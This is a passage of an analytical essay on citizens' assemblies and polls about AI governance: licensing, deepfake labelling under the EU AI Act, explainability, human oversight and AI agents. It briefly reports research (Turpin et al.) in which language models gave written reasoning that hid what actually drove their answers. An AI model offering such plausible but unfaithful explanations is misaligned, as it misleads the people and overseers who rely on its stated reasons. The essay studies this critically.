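which for 31% and 27% of 734 people is 2.8 points. The gap would have to exceed about 5.5 points to be distinguishable from chance, and it is 4. The government's lead of 14 points over independent bodies is far outside that range. Of the 69% who named anybody, two thirds chose a public authority at some level, a quarter chose independent bodies and fewer than one in ten chose the companies. In the same survey, 70% wanted public authorities to frame the development of AI strictly, and 12% disagreed.

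Most of these respondents therefore considered independence from companies essential, while a minority wanted independence from government. The questionnaire may make that minority look smaller than it is, because its examples of independent bodies were NGOs and expert committees. Respondents who wanted a public authority that ministers cannot instruct, like the central banks of many countries, had to decide whether the independent-body option or "the Swiss government" was closer to what they wanted.

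The assembly that followed seems to have wanted something in between. Its members assigned strategy to a federal office and the checking of good practice to an independent audit body. They also proposed a cybercrime task force of "members of government, police and independent experts", where "independent" means from outside the state.

The Belgian members were closer to the majority in the Swiss survey. They wanted experts to be independent but elected officials to make the decisions. They suggested that companies pay for a fund to verify data, with the government as its watchdog. They wanted EU political actors alone to be in charge of rules on deepfakes, so that responsibility would not be scattered.

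In the United States, the Public Assembly on High-Risk AI considered four uses of AI: administrative systems, health, search and face recognition, according to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Public Opinion on AI*. Baobao Zhang, who led the project, reports in Tech Policy Press that a majority wanted government agencies and the courts, not developers, to determine who is accountable when an AI system causes harm. This finding concerns harm that has already happened, and does not show whether members would have let an agency hold back a system that had not yet harmed anyone.

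The Australian jurors wanted an independent body to manage a national charter on AI in healthcare, with all interested groups represented and a chair independent of "the health system and investors". Their reasons were neutrality and the need to balance board members' interests. Governments run much of Australia's health system, so such a chair would have some distance from the state as well as from industry. The Irish jury's proposal would achieve something similar through two bodies, a regulator and a separate commissioner who could point out where compliance needed strengthening.

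The Maryland survey can't be placed on this scale. Its test was "government-run", and respondents had no independent version to choose instead.

### Whether anyone asked for a licence

The Australian jury on healthcare AI asked for approval before release, and the Irish jury on the same subject probably did too. The Swiss members could have proposed a licence for AI in general but did not. The Belgian members, whose organisers had steered them away from detailed recommendations, suggested penalties and removal instead. Davies remarked that many Belgian messages resembled the findings of the British People's Panel, but this is too general to show that the British panel wanted any of these powers in particular. Americans in the Maryland surveys supported a compulsory test by about four to one, but the researchers had written the proposal. None of these groups asked for AI companies or the most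 capable general-purpose systems to be licensed.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed such a licence to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, asking for an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability. The argument for a licence is that regulators can remove a product from the market only after people have started using it. If a system can do serious damage in its first weeks, or damage that nobody can undo, an order to withdraw it comes too late. A licence also puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows its system best, and gives it a reason to test properly.

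The cost is delay, along with the occasional refusal of a good product. Let p be the share of systems that would do serious harm, s the share of those that the authority's test would catch, H the harm that one of them would do before anybody could remove it, and C the average cost per system of testing, delay and wrongful refusal. A licence does better than removal alone if

p × s × H > C.

If one system in 50 is harmful and the test catches half of those, the harm from a single bad system has to be more than 100 times the cost of putting an average system through the process for approval to be worthwhile. This may well be true of a cancer detector. A missed cancer is serious, and the detector can be tested against current medical practice, so the test catches a reasonably high share of harmful systems. There is no agreed standard of current practice for a general-purpose chatbot, so no one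 knows what share a test would catch. Supporters of licensing for frontier AI argue that the harm could be enormous. Opponents doubt that, or doubt that any test would catch the dangerous system. The health juries' support for approval therefore does not carry over to general-purpose systems without an argument about both the size of the harm and the share of harmful systems a test would catch.

Another objection is that licensing protects large firms. The cost of approval is mostly fixed, so the cost per customer falls as a company grows. A €2 million approval costs two cents per user for a firm with 100 million users and €200 per user for one with 10,000. Large firms can also afford staff to negotiate with the authority, and they can influence the criteria. On this view, it is unsurprising that the head of a leading company asked for licences. A threshold like Altman's would partly address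 the objection by exempting small developers, but they would pay the full cost once they grew large enough to compete.

Respondents in Maryland's surveys heard a version of the case for licensing, including the comparison with drugs and arguments for testing before use. They also heard that regulation would stifle innovation. Kull and colleagues report that majorities found this and other opposing arguments convincing but still supported the proposals. They do not list the protection of large firms among the opposing arguments. In Switzerland, the members heard two national politicians speak on governance and regulation, among other subjects. The EPFL AI Center's summary of the talks mentions neither licences nor their effect on competition.

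The gap matters because participants worried about concentrated power. In a key message, the Belgian members called monopolies unsustainable and a danger to democracy, and they wanted several European AI companies to grow instead of one. They also recognised that controls agreed worldwide might slow Europe down and help other powers. The Australian jurors encouraged free and open-source software in healthcare, partly to "avoid creating and supporting monopolies", but set an approval standard that small developers would struggle to meet. Nobody seems to have asked them to consider these two wishes together. A future jury on licensing could start by asking whether its members would accept fewer suppliers in return for a test before release, or would want the public to pay for the test.

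## Transparency about AI use

The Belgian and Swiss assemblies both wanted transparency rules. These are lighter than licensing because a company doesn't need permission to sell its product and only has to disclose information about the product.

Participants did not always want the same information disclosed. For example, a woman applying for a loan on a bank's website may want to know whether the adviser in the chat window is a person, whether the satisfied customer in the advertisement exists and, if the bank turns her down, why. She, or more likely an expert acting for her, may also want to see the data that the developers used to train the system. A rule could require any one of these disclosures without the others, and could let a regulator inspect the training data without her knowing.

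### Knowing that it is a machine

In the survey that preceded the Swiss assembly, 90% of the 734 respondents agreed that AI systems should always make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine, and 2% disagreed. The EPFL AI Center calls this the strongest consensus among the statements listed, the next highest of which got 70%.

The figure shows that hardly anyone objects to such a notice. It is weaker evidence that people care a great deal about it, because they could agree without giving up anything else. Another question asked them to choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Data protection received 36.4% of all answers and was chosen by 68% of people, which implies about 1.87 answers per person. "Ethical guidelines and AI transparency" received 21.8% of answers, so roughly 41% of people chose it. The share who would have chosen transparency alone is probably lower, because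 that option combines it with ethical guidelines.

The assembly's proposals do not require chatbots to be identified. The preamble comes close, because the members wanted everyone to be able to choose whether to use AI, and people can only choose if they know AI is involved. The members also urged people to avoid humanising AI.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This applies to Swiss companies with customers in the EU, but not to those that serve only Swiss customers.

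A chatbot can inform its user with a notice, but smart glasses also record people nearby. In the forums on AI wearables that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with Meta, participants in both the United States and India most strongly supported letting users control when the device passively processes its surroundings and when it actively captures data. These controls cover the wearer's consent, but not whether bystanders should see a warning light or be asked for permission.

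Bystanders' interests came up mainly in the question of who should make the rules for wearables. American participants consistently wanted individuals to decide how they use wearables, in public as well as in private, although they gave workplaces and schools the main say on their own premises. Indian participants slightly preferred government rules in public spaces and also wanted governments to have a significant role in workplaces and schools. With 250 people in the Indian sample, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the slight preference could be due to chance. The American preference is harder on bystanders because, in practice, it lets the wearer decide.

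Participants also broadly supported AI agents that respond to emotional cues. On a phone, such an agent would respond to the user's own cues, but on glasses it could read the face of the person the wearer is talking to. Article 50 of the AI Act requires deployers of emotion recognition systems to inform the people exposed to them, but the Act does not treat private, non-professional users as deployers. A shop whose staff wore such glasses would have to tell its customers, but a private wearer would not have to tell anyone.

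### The Belgian case against deepfakes

The Belgian panel wanted the AI Act to treat deepfakes and AI-generated fake news as high risk. According to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, the members cited fake nude images, destroyed or invented reputations, and bullying. They also warned of "a trust gap, for both reliable and unreliable information", because people who have to be wary of every image stop believing the true ones too. They added that algorithms amplify deepfakes and deepen divisions, and that undemocratic governments use them to manipulate people in other countries and influence elections.

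The harm is serious, but the high-risk class is poorly suited to addressing it. The Act puts a system in that class mostly because of its intended use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and then requires the provider to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. These duties suit a company that sells recruitment software. But someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate with a general image generator doesn't provide a system, so the duties would fall on the maker of the generator, whose customers mostly produce harmless pictures.

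The members may have sensed this, because most of their practical proposals do not depend on the class. They wanted prompt and deterrent sanctions for making and spreading illegal deepfakes, and a procedure that ordinary victims can use. They acknowledged that this would take money and staff that the police lack. They held the people who develop and use AI responsible, never the system itself. Among the "avenues to explore" they listed:

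- a European or global label for AI-generated images
- a duty on users of AI, with media and political parties as the examples, to disclose when they have used it, and sanctions if they fail to
- a European document with which the maker of a deepfake asks the person shown for explicit permission
- browser tools that prevent the use of personal images
- faster detection of foreign interference

Read literally, the disclosure duty covers even a newspaper's transcription software and a party's spelling checker. If nearly every article carried a notice, readers would soon ignore the notices, including any that mattered.

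### What the AI Act requires now

EU legislators have left deepfakes outside the high-risk class and dealt with them in two other ways.

Providers of AI generators must embed a machine-readable mark in everything their systems produce. This duty has applied since August 2026, with an extension to December for some providers. Anyone who uses such a system to make a deepfake, other than for private purposes, must also label it visibly. *Label Me This* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker, discusses the guidelines on these duties that the European Commission published on 12 November. Deployers, as these users are called, cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, since viewers cannot perceive it. A deepfake needs a label even if nobody meant to deceive. A company that commissions an advertising agency and lets the agency decide whether to use AI is not a deployer, but a brand that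 picks the tools or sets the parameters probably is. A label does not legalise content that is unlawful for another reason, such as misleading advertising. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Deployers must also disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that meets both conditions therefore has to disclose much less than the Belgian members wanted.

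For fake nudes, however, the law is now stricter than the panel proposed. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell AI systems in the EU for making intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. According to N1's *EU zabranio 'deepfake' pornografiju* (2026), a Croatian news report, providers must build in safeguards against such images, and fines go up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover. Companies may sell high-risk systems that meet the requirements, but they may not sell prohibited systems at all. N1 also reports that up to 95% of deepfakes online are pornographic images made without consent, and that 99% of the targets are women. If so, the ban covers most deepfakes. It leaves fake speeches by candidates to the labelling rule, though one such speech could damage an election more than thousands of other deepfakes.

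How well that rule works depends on whether people apply the labels and what viewers conclude from them. Jones Walker notes that the people most responsible for fraud and impersonation are the least likely to label anything. European Law Blog's *Full Steam Ahead, But Towards What?* reviews behavioural experiments and finds mixed evidence on how viewers respond. In some experiments, labels reduced belief in accurate claims. In others, they made people less willing to share headlines, true or false, because readers assumed that a machine had written everything without human oversight. Labels can also make unlabelled content seem more truthful, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect.

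That last effect is partly rational. Suppose 30 of every 100 pictures in a feed are fake and 20 of the fakes carry a label. Only 10 of the 80 unlabelled pictures are then fake, or 12.5% rather than 30%, so a viewer is right to trust them more than she trusted the original 100. But those 10 fakes come from people who ignored the rule, and they are the most likely to be meant to deceive her. Labels may well narrow the Belgian members' trust gap for honest pictures while also making viewers trust dishonest ones more than before.

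### Switzerland's label for human work

The Swiss members proposed a label for work made by humans under their fourth issue, on the origin and traceability of what people and machines produce. Their example was a mark called "Swiss valid ®", with proof of human creation and a tamper-proof digital signature, perhaps on a blockchain. They wanted the federal government to recognise the label and help spread it in Switzerland and abroad.

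A label for human-made work has the advantage of not relying on deceivers to be honest. Painters and reporters have a reason to apply for it, and someone who sells machine-made pictures as paintings has to deceive the issuer to get it. However, it disadvantages people who did nothing wrong, because an amateur who never applies is left unlabelled, just like a content farm. Until most human work carries the label, viewers can infer almost nothing from its absence.

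Proving that a person made a work is also harder than signing it. A digital signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not how the file was made. A writer can retype a chatbot's essay and sign it. To certify human creation, an issuer would need evidence of the process, such as drafts or raw camera files, or cameras that sign each picture as they take it. Some manufacturers already sell such cameras, which use a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The standard can also record later edits.

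Both assemblies connected labels with copyright, but they differ on whether AI may use a work when its author has said nothing. The Swiss proposal is to "allow the author to refuse the use and modification of their work by AI", so use is apparently permitted until the author refuses. The Belgian members suggested a system in which developers and others must get permission first. The difference matters most for the many authors who will never hear of either system. EU law is closer to the Swiss version because the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access mine works for data unless the rights holder has reserved the right.

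The Belgian members also objected that when somebody asks an AI application for a work in another artist's style, the maker of the new work earns money and the original artist gets none. They wanted copyright revised so that "source creators" receive compensation, and AI works labelled with the names of the artists that the system drew on. Identifying those artists is feasible if the user typed an artist's name. Otherwise, a generator draws on millions of pictures at once, and no reliable method exists for working out whose pictures contributed to a particular result. Copyright also generally doesn't protect styles, so compensating the artist in the members' example would require a new right, not just better enforcement of copyright.

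### A photograph retouched with AI

The two labels are easiest to compare using a picture made partly with AI. For example, a press photographer might photograph a demonstration at night and then edit the picture. The Act exempts tools from the marking duty if they only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the original, and it defines a deepfake as something that would falsely appear authentic. The Swiss members did not say how much AI help their label would allow. The table uses the strict reading, under which any use of AI disqualifies the work.

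| What the photographer does | Label for AI images, by the Act's tests | Swiss label, read strictly |
|---|---|---|
| AI removes graininess from the dark picture | Not needed | Refused |
| AI erases a passer-by at the edge | Arguable | Refused |
| AI doubles the size of the crowd | Needed | Refused |
| No editing, but the caption names the wrong city | Not needed | Granted |

On a strict reading, the Swiss label treats cleaning up a picture the same as inventing a crowd. It would also exclude a large share of ordinary photographs, because phones routinely use machine learning to process images. A lenient reading would allow small improvements, but the issuer would have to decide what counts as small. The Act draws the same distinction, and erasing a passer-by is a borderline case under both systems.

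The two kinds of label still differ in how they affect misclassified pictures. Where AI images carry the label, viewers tend to take unlabelled pictures for real, so a doctored photograph that escapes the label is more likely to be believed. Where human work carries the label, an unlabelled picture is of unknown origin, so an honest photographer who is denied the label for removing some graininess can't use it to show that the picture is real. A newspaper that wants to catch every fake should prefer the Swiss method of labelling human work. A photographers' union would probably prefer the Belgian method of labelling AI images, although its members would also suffer if viewers assumed that a lightly edited picture labelled "AI" was made entirely by a machine.

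Neither method prevents people from using genuine images misleadingly. During recent school protests in France, according to European Law Blog, people circulated genuine but unrelated footage of riots to connect particular ethnic groups with violence. That footage would have qualified for a certificate of human creation.

### The panel on democratic resilience

The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience emphasised people's ability to check information, which they need when a caption is wrong. The panel finished on 22 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. Its 23 recommendations fall under four priorities, including "Information and technology". *Cetățenii europeni propun 23 de recomandări pentru consolidarea democrației în UE*, a Romanian news report from Calea Europeană, describes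 the aim as giving people access to reliable information, safe online spaces and media education so that they can recognise attempts at manipulation, and letting them benefit from new technologies while the risks are managed.

This position on AI is very general and is compatible with either kind of label. The more concrete ideas concern how people learn to judge information. Portfolio's *Brüsszel a demokrácia védelméről kérdezett, az európaiak az üres lakásokat is megadóztatnák* (2026) describes a proposal for adults to discuss the news with journalists in a library or café. Schools would hold an ungraded democracy day on which pupils aged eight and over swap sides in a debate. The organisers had reserved a third of the places for people aged 16 to 29, which may partly explain the interest in schools.

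The members acknowledged that the people who come to the news discussions may already agree with one another. Media education for adults has a similar problem, since it tends to reach those who look for it. The Belgian panel had also placed "a lot of responsibility" on individuals to stay critical, but said they need help from schools, local governments, the media, social media providers and the makers of deepfake software. AI was only one of the European panel's many themes, so its brief treatment of AI is weak evidence of how much its members cared about it. The Commission intends to use the recommendations in its work on the European Democracy Shield, its programme for protecting democracy.

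### Accuracy or an explanation

Labels and notices cost a company little, but requiring AI systems to explain their decisions can make them less accurate, because the systems that predict best are often those whose workings nobody can follow. Two English citizens' juries, in Coventry and Manchester, considered this trade-off in 2019, each with 18 jurors and five days of hearings. They were commissioned by a patient-safety research centre and the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, which was preparing guidance on explaining AI decisions. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste et al., 2021) reports the results.

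The jurors compared three systems. One followed rules and could fully explain its decisions, but was less accurate than a human expert. Another was as accurate as the expert and could partly explain its decisions. The third, a deep-learning system, was more accurate than the expert but could not explain its decisions. Jurors voted for one system in each of four cases: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys with patients, shortlisting job applicants, and selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme.

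In the two health cases, jurors' votes favoured accuracy over explanation. In the other two, jurors valued explanation as much as accuracy, or more. Those who preferred accuracy cited the decision's effect on the individual and society, and more efficient services. Those who preferred explanation said that it lets people learn and improve their prospects, and makes bias easier to find and correct. An explanation can show a rejected applicant that she needs a certificate, but a stroke patient has no comparable use for the reasons behind a scan result, at least in the first hour.

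Some arithmetic makes the difference clearer. Let e be the error rate of the system that explains itself, f the lower error rate of the opaque one, and c the share of the first system's errors that people notice and get reversed because they have the explanation. If nobody can correct the opaque system's errors, the explainable system ends up with fewer mistakes only if

e(1 − c) < f, or c > 1 − f/e.

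If the explainable system is wrong in 15% of cases and the opaque one in 5%, people have to catch and correct more than two thirds of the explainable system's errors for it to end up with fewer mistakes. With strokes, they would catch almost none, because treatment cannot wait while someone disputes the diagnosis, so choosing the explainable system means about 1,000 extra mistakes per 10,000 patients. A kidney transplant is also hard to reverse. A job applicant has more time and knows her own career better than the software does, but two thirds is a lot even there, since most rejected applicants never complain. So the jurors' votes on jobs and offenders make more sense if they valued explanations for their own sake, or cared more about bias against one group than about the total number of errors.

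The juries' choice between accuracy and explanation was also starker than it sometimes is in practice. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that for data in orderly tables, such as criminal records, simple models that people can read often predict about as well as opaque ones. If she is right, the offender case may not have required a trade-off between accuracy and explanation. Deep learning has a clearer advantage with images, such as brain scans.

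Measured accuracy can also mislead. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A readable model trained on the data learned that asthma lowers the risk, because hospitals had been sending asthma patients straight to intensive care, where treatment saved them. A system that used this rule to send them home would have scored well on past records but led to deaths. The researchers found the error because they could read the rule. They decided against using the more accurate neural network, which might have learned the same rule without their being able to see it. This is the best argument against the juries' health votes, because explanations in medicine also serve doctors and engineers, who do have time to use them.

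The Belgian panel also favoured explanations because people accept an outcome more readily if they understand how and why it was reached. That is probably true, but it holds for wrong decisions too. An applicant given a fluent and plausible reason may drop a justified complaint, and such reasons have become very easy to produce since 2019. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) rearranged the examples in their prompts so that the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Jurors today would need to consider a fourth system that is accurate and always offers an explanation, which may be false.

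Explanations also have smaller drawbacks. Staff have to write or check them, companies may have to reveal trade secrets, and applicants who learn which phrases score well will add them to their CVs. These drawbacks are easier to justify when the person can act on the explanation, so Colorado's legislature paired reasons with a right to appeal.

### Inspecting data and models

A patient who gives up an explanation has to rely on the system's reported accuracy, so experts need to inspect the data or models to check it. The Belgian members wanted the EU to have access to training data, and nearly three quarters of Americans in the Maryland surveys wanted companies to tell the government how they had trained their systems.

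The Swiss members proposed no such duty, but they asked for lasting public funding for research and gave the Apertus project as one example. Apertus is a language model that Swiss public institutions released in 2025 with its code and documentation of its training data. Anyone with the skills can examine it, while a regulator's findings about a private model may stay confidential. Its release does not oblige companies to disclose anything about their own models.

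The Belgian members wrote that free access to AI technology increases "the potential for abuse by unfriendly countries". Confidential inspection by an authority avoids this risk, but the public then has to trust the inspector instead of the company.

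## Human control over decisions made with AI

Inspectors may find that a system is accurate on average, but that is little help to a patient whose scan it misreads. Participants in several exercises therefore also wanted people to keep control of individual decisions. Keeping a "human in the loop" can mean several arrangements, which protect people to very different degrees. At a bank that uses AI to assess loan applications, they would look like this:

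| Arrangement | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | An employee approves or rejects the system's recommendation | A busy employee may approve everything |
| Participation throughout | An employee chooses what information the system considers, talks to the applicant and can step in at any stage | It uses up much of the time that AI was supposed to save |
| Appeal | The applicant asks an employee to reconsider the decision | People who never complain get no benefit |
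| Refusal | The applicant asks the bank to decide without AI | The alternative may be slow, expensive or missing |

A bank could offer sign-off, participation, appeal or refusal without offering the other three. Sign-off and participation give power to the bank's staff, while appeal and refusal give it to the applicant.

### Why the Belgian panel wanted people involved throughout

The Belgian members knew that EU law already required human oversight in many cases, but they wrote that citizens were still worried. According to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, they attributed this worry to a need for human contact, which people fear will disappear. Their key message was that people should take part throughout a decision, so that they can explain or intervene, rather than only having "the last word at the end of a decision-making process". The members thought this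 especially important where the risk is high and where organisations use AI without people's explicit consent.

Their reasoning is spread over several chapters, but it can be put in order:

1. Humans and AI systems both make mistakes.
2. Others can hold a person accountable for a mistake.
3. So a person should make the final decision.
4. A person who relies on the system's judgement instead of their own observations may overlook something, so involvement only at the end is too late.
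5. People can only play this part if they keep their skills. Doctors must stay well trained, and every profession needs enough basic knowledge to take over if AI fails, for example in a cyberattack or a power cut.

The third step is the most open to challenge. In their chapter on research, the same members wrote that AI doesn't get tired and makes fewer errors than people in determining results. If so, a person with the final say could make outcomes worse. Let a be the system's error rate, d the share of its errors that the person catches, and w the share of its correct results that the person wrongly overturns. The person reduces the number of mistakes only if

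a × d > (1 − a) × w.

If the system is wrong in 5% of cases and the person catches half of its errors, the person does more harm than good by overturning more than about 2.6% of its correct results. Experiments suggest this is a real problem. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the people were more accurate than the system and worsen them when the system was more accurate.

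The members' case rests on accountability, however, and they could reasonably accept a few more errors to have somebody who must answer for them. (Who is legally responsible is a separate matter.) But holding a person accountable is fair only if they could have prevented the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system's failure that they had little power to stop, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An employee who has a minute to approve a finished recommendation is in that position. This is a better argument for the fourth step than the one the members gave, because it holds even if the employee would have missed nothing.

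### Medical diagnosis

The members applied the principle to medicine and defence. In medicine, they thought people would trust AI only if doctors take part in the whole process and it is clear who decides. AI could supply information but should not prescribe medication or decide anything on its own. They were thinking especially of doctors who have treated a patient for years and know a history that the system lacks. Some members saw an advantage in AI's distance from the patient, since it might correct for family doctors who are not specialists or doctors who work only with certain pharmaceutical companies.

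A study of breast screening supports the members' distrust of involving people only at the end. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right in about 82% of cases when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%. Even the very experienced radiologists often followed a wrong suggestion, so having them sign off at the end would have caught far fewer errors than their skill implied.

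One remedy is for the doctor to record her own assessment before she sees the system's. This satisfies the Belgian demand but saves no time on the diagnosis. In their chapter on work, the members instead expected savings from administrative tasks, which they wanted AI to take over so that healthcare workers could spend more time with patients. They considered guaranteed contact with a doctor as important as the human in the loop.

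Their argument about the patient's history is weaker for specialists. A radiologist who reads a stroke scan at night has usually never met the patient, and any delay means more brain tissue dies. The English juries that preferred an accurate system to an explainable one were considering cases like this, but they voted on which system to use, not on whether a doctor should be able to overrule it.

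### Military targeting

On defence, the Belgian members wanted humans to keep ultimate responsibility, even when machines operate in the field. Yet they could accept a decision by a machine, provided people intervene at the input stage and control the data it uses. They thought AI might hit targets more accurately and so reduce collateral damage. They also described it as rational and free of emotion, and thought it might sometimes choose not to enter a conflict.

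The panel allowed machines more freedom in war than in hospitals, although a targeting error can kill just as a missed diagnosis can. The arguments for allowing this freedom in war were similar to those that some members had made unsuccessfully for AI in medicine. The members gave no reason for the difference, but perhaps they compared the machine with a frightened soldier in one case and with a trusted family doctor in the other.

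Controlling the inputs works better for some kinds of error than others. If a list of military sites is out of date, correcting it once improves every later decision, whereas an officer who checks individual strikes may never notice the pattern. But checking the data in advance can't catch later changes, such as a family moving into a building an hour before the strike. Control of the inputs may therefore be enough for a fixed target like a radar station, but it is a poor safeguard when the target is a person in a crowd. Accurate weapons don't solve this, because they can still be aimed at the wrong house.

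A final check by a person can also involve almost no scrutiny. In April 2024, shortly before the panel's last weekend, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Israel's military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said its analysts examine targets independently. If the report is right, the officers had the final say but little control. The Belgian rule would have required people to examine how the system chose its targets, but the defence passage, read literally, would also have allowed the army to drop the final check.

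### The Swiss wish to choose

The Swiss assembly used the slogan "AI, good servant, bad master". According to the EPFL AI Center, the members did not want AI to make decisions in their place and called for limits on the "autonomous decision-making capacity" of AI systems. They also did not want people to use AI systematically in every area of life, and they wanted everyone to be able to choose whether to use it at all.

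These demands appear only in the preamble, which the organisers based on spontaneous remarks that participants made at the end. The members formally approved the issues, objectives and proposals, and none of the proposals limits autonomous decisions or creates a right to refuse AI. The slogan is therefore good evidence of the assembly's mood but weak evidence of support for any specific rule. It also doesn't specify which autonomous decisions should be off limits, and few people would want to make by hand the thousands that a spam filter makes each day.

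The proposals offer more indirect support for the wish to choose. The members wanted more public money for sports clubs, scouts, theatre and similar activities, so that Switzerland would not become an "all-AI" world. This funding would make it easier to live with less AI, but would not help someone whose insurer answers only through a chatbot.

People who want a choice about AI may want to avoid using it themselves, for instance by writing their own letters, or may not want others to use it on them, for instance when a hospital analyses their scans. The Swiss wording clearly covers only the first case. So does the Belgian text, which says that pupils should learn that AI is an option and that schools should neither ban it nor make it compulsory. The Belgian members also wanted a right of access to AI, which is compatible with a right not to use it as long as nobody has to use AI to get an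 ordinary service.

A right to refuse other people's use of AI would be harder to grant. A hospital could have a doctor read a scan without AI, but a bank could not let customers opt out of automated fraud detection, because fraudsters would be the first to do so. The right is also only as useful as the alternative to AI. If 2% of patients refuse AI, the hospital has to keep enough staff who can work without it, and those staff will get less practice each year. The Swiss wish therefore depends on the Belgian demand that professionals keep their basic skills.

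Neither assembly asked for a right of appeal to a person, perhaps because the law already contained one. EU data protection law lets people contest a decision and obtain human intervention if the decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. Swiss law has a similar provision. Because the EU rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a bank might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

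### What people would let an AI agent do

The person overseeing an AI agent is usually its user, who decides how much it may do without asking, for example when booking a trip or paying a bill. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India considered this question in an online deliberative poll by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab.

Participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, for repetitive ones. They were cautious about medical and financial tasks, but more open to them with safeguards for privacy or user control, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. They also consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

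Some tasks are both repetitive and financial, such as paying the same electricity bill every month, and people may well feel differently about these than about moving their savings. The lab and Meta summarize the results in words, without before-and-after percentages, so their summaries don't show whether the discussions changed many minds about delegation or mostly confirmed what people already thought. Meta refers readers to a full report for the percentages.

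The forum also found no difference between the countries over which tasks to delegate. In both countries, participants preferred agents that adapt to the user's culture to standardised ones, and they wanted the agent to ask about norms instead of inferring them from location or language. If the sample was split evenly between Americans and Indians, a gap of less than about 9 points near 50% support could not be distinguished from chance.

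AI companies helped to convene the forum, and the results suit them fairly well. Participants did not rule out the riskiest and probably most lucrative uses, and the safeguard that made them more open, an approval button, is cheap to build. One of Meta's two guiding questions was where users "see the most value in AI agents", which assumes that they see some. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, was not a complete outsider, since it helped to check the briefing materials and is named as an adviser in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. But it has no obvious wish to leave the companies in charge. Its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* argues that labs alone should not decide how agents evolve, and that people are settling questions of autonomy and oversight by default.

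Approval before the final step is a form of sign-off and has the weakness that the Belgian members identified. An agent that compares 40 flights and presents one has already made most of the decision, and it may have shared the user's data in the process. Frequent requests also wear people down. If an agent takes 20 actions a day, one in 1,000 of them harmful, and asks about every one, the user gets 7,300 requests a year. About seven of those will be for harmful actions, and the user will probably approve them out of habit. If the agent asks only about payments and medical matters, perhaps once a day, the user may still read the requests. The participants' distinction between low-risk and high-risk tasks therefore makes approval more effective, provided the agent or its developer sorts the tasks correctly.

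### The Norwegian poll on decisions by officials

Learning about AI can also make people more willing to have it used on them. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports on a deliberative poll in Norway, run with Fishkin and Alice Siu of the Stanford lab. The poll covered three decisions: where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to release on parole.

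The researchers drew about 24,000 people from the national population register and recruited 207 of them. In June and September 2022, 118 of them discussed AI, while the other 89 discussed carbon capture and storage as a control group. Each event was a five-hour online session in the usual format of a deliberative poll. Before and after the event, both groups rated their support for AI in each decision on a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (support very strongly).

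The averages and estimated effects are in the article's statistical supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024). Its regression table seems to have the refugee and parole columns the wrong way round, because the column headed "refugee" starts at 3.53 for the controls, close to their average of 3.49 on parole and far from their 4.19 on refugees. With the columns swapped back, the results are:

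| Decision | AI group, before | AI group, after | Controls, before | Controls, after | Estimated effect (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 | +0.94 (0.46 to 1.42) |
| Inviting people on sick leave | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 | +0.85 (0.31 to 1.40) |
| Granting parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 | +1.00 (0.37 to 1.63) |

The effects are large for a single day, at more than half the typical spread of people's answers. The controls hardly moved, so neither outside events nor the mere act of deliberating is likely to explain the change. The design can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of persuasion. Participants' rating of their own knowledge of AI rose by only about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, while their support rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale. They may have learned a few important facts, or the briefings and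 experts may have made AI sound attractive.

The participants were also more educated than the people who were drawn but did not take part (61% had higher education, against 36%). Weighting by age, gender and county left the results almost unchanged, but those weights do not correct for education. The poll took place before ChatGPT's release, when few people had used such a system.

### Whether acceptance and control conflict

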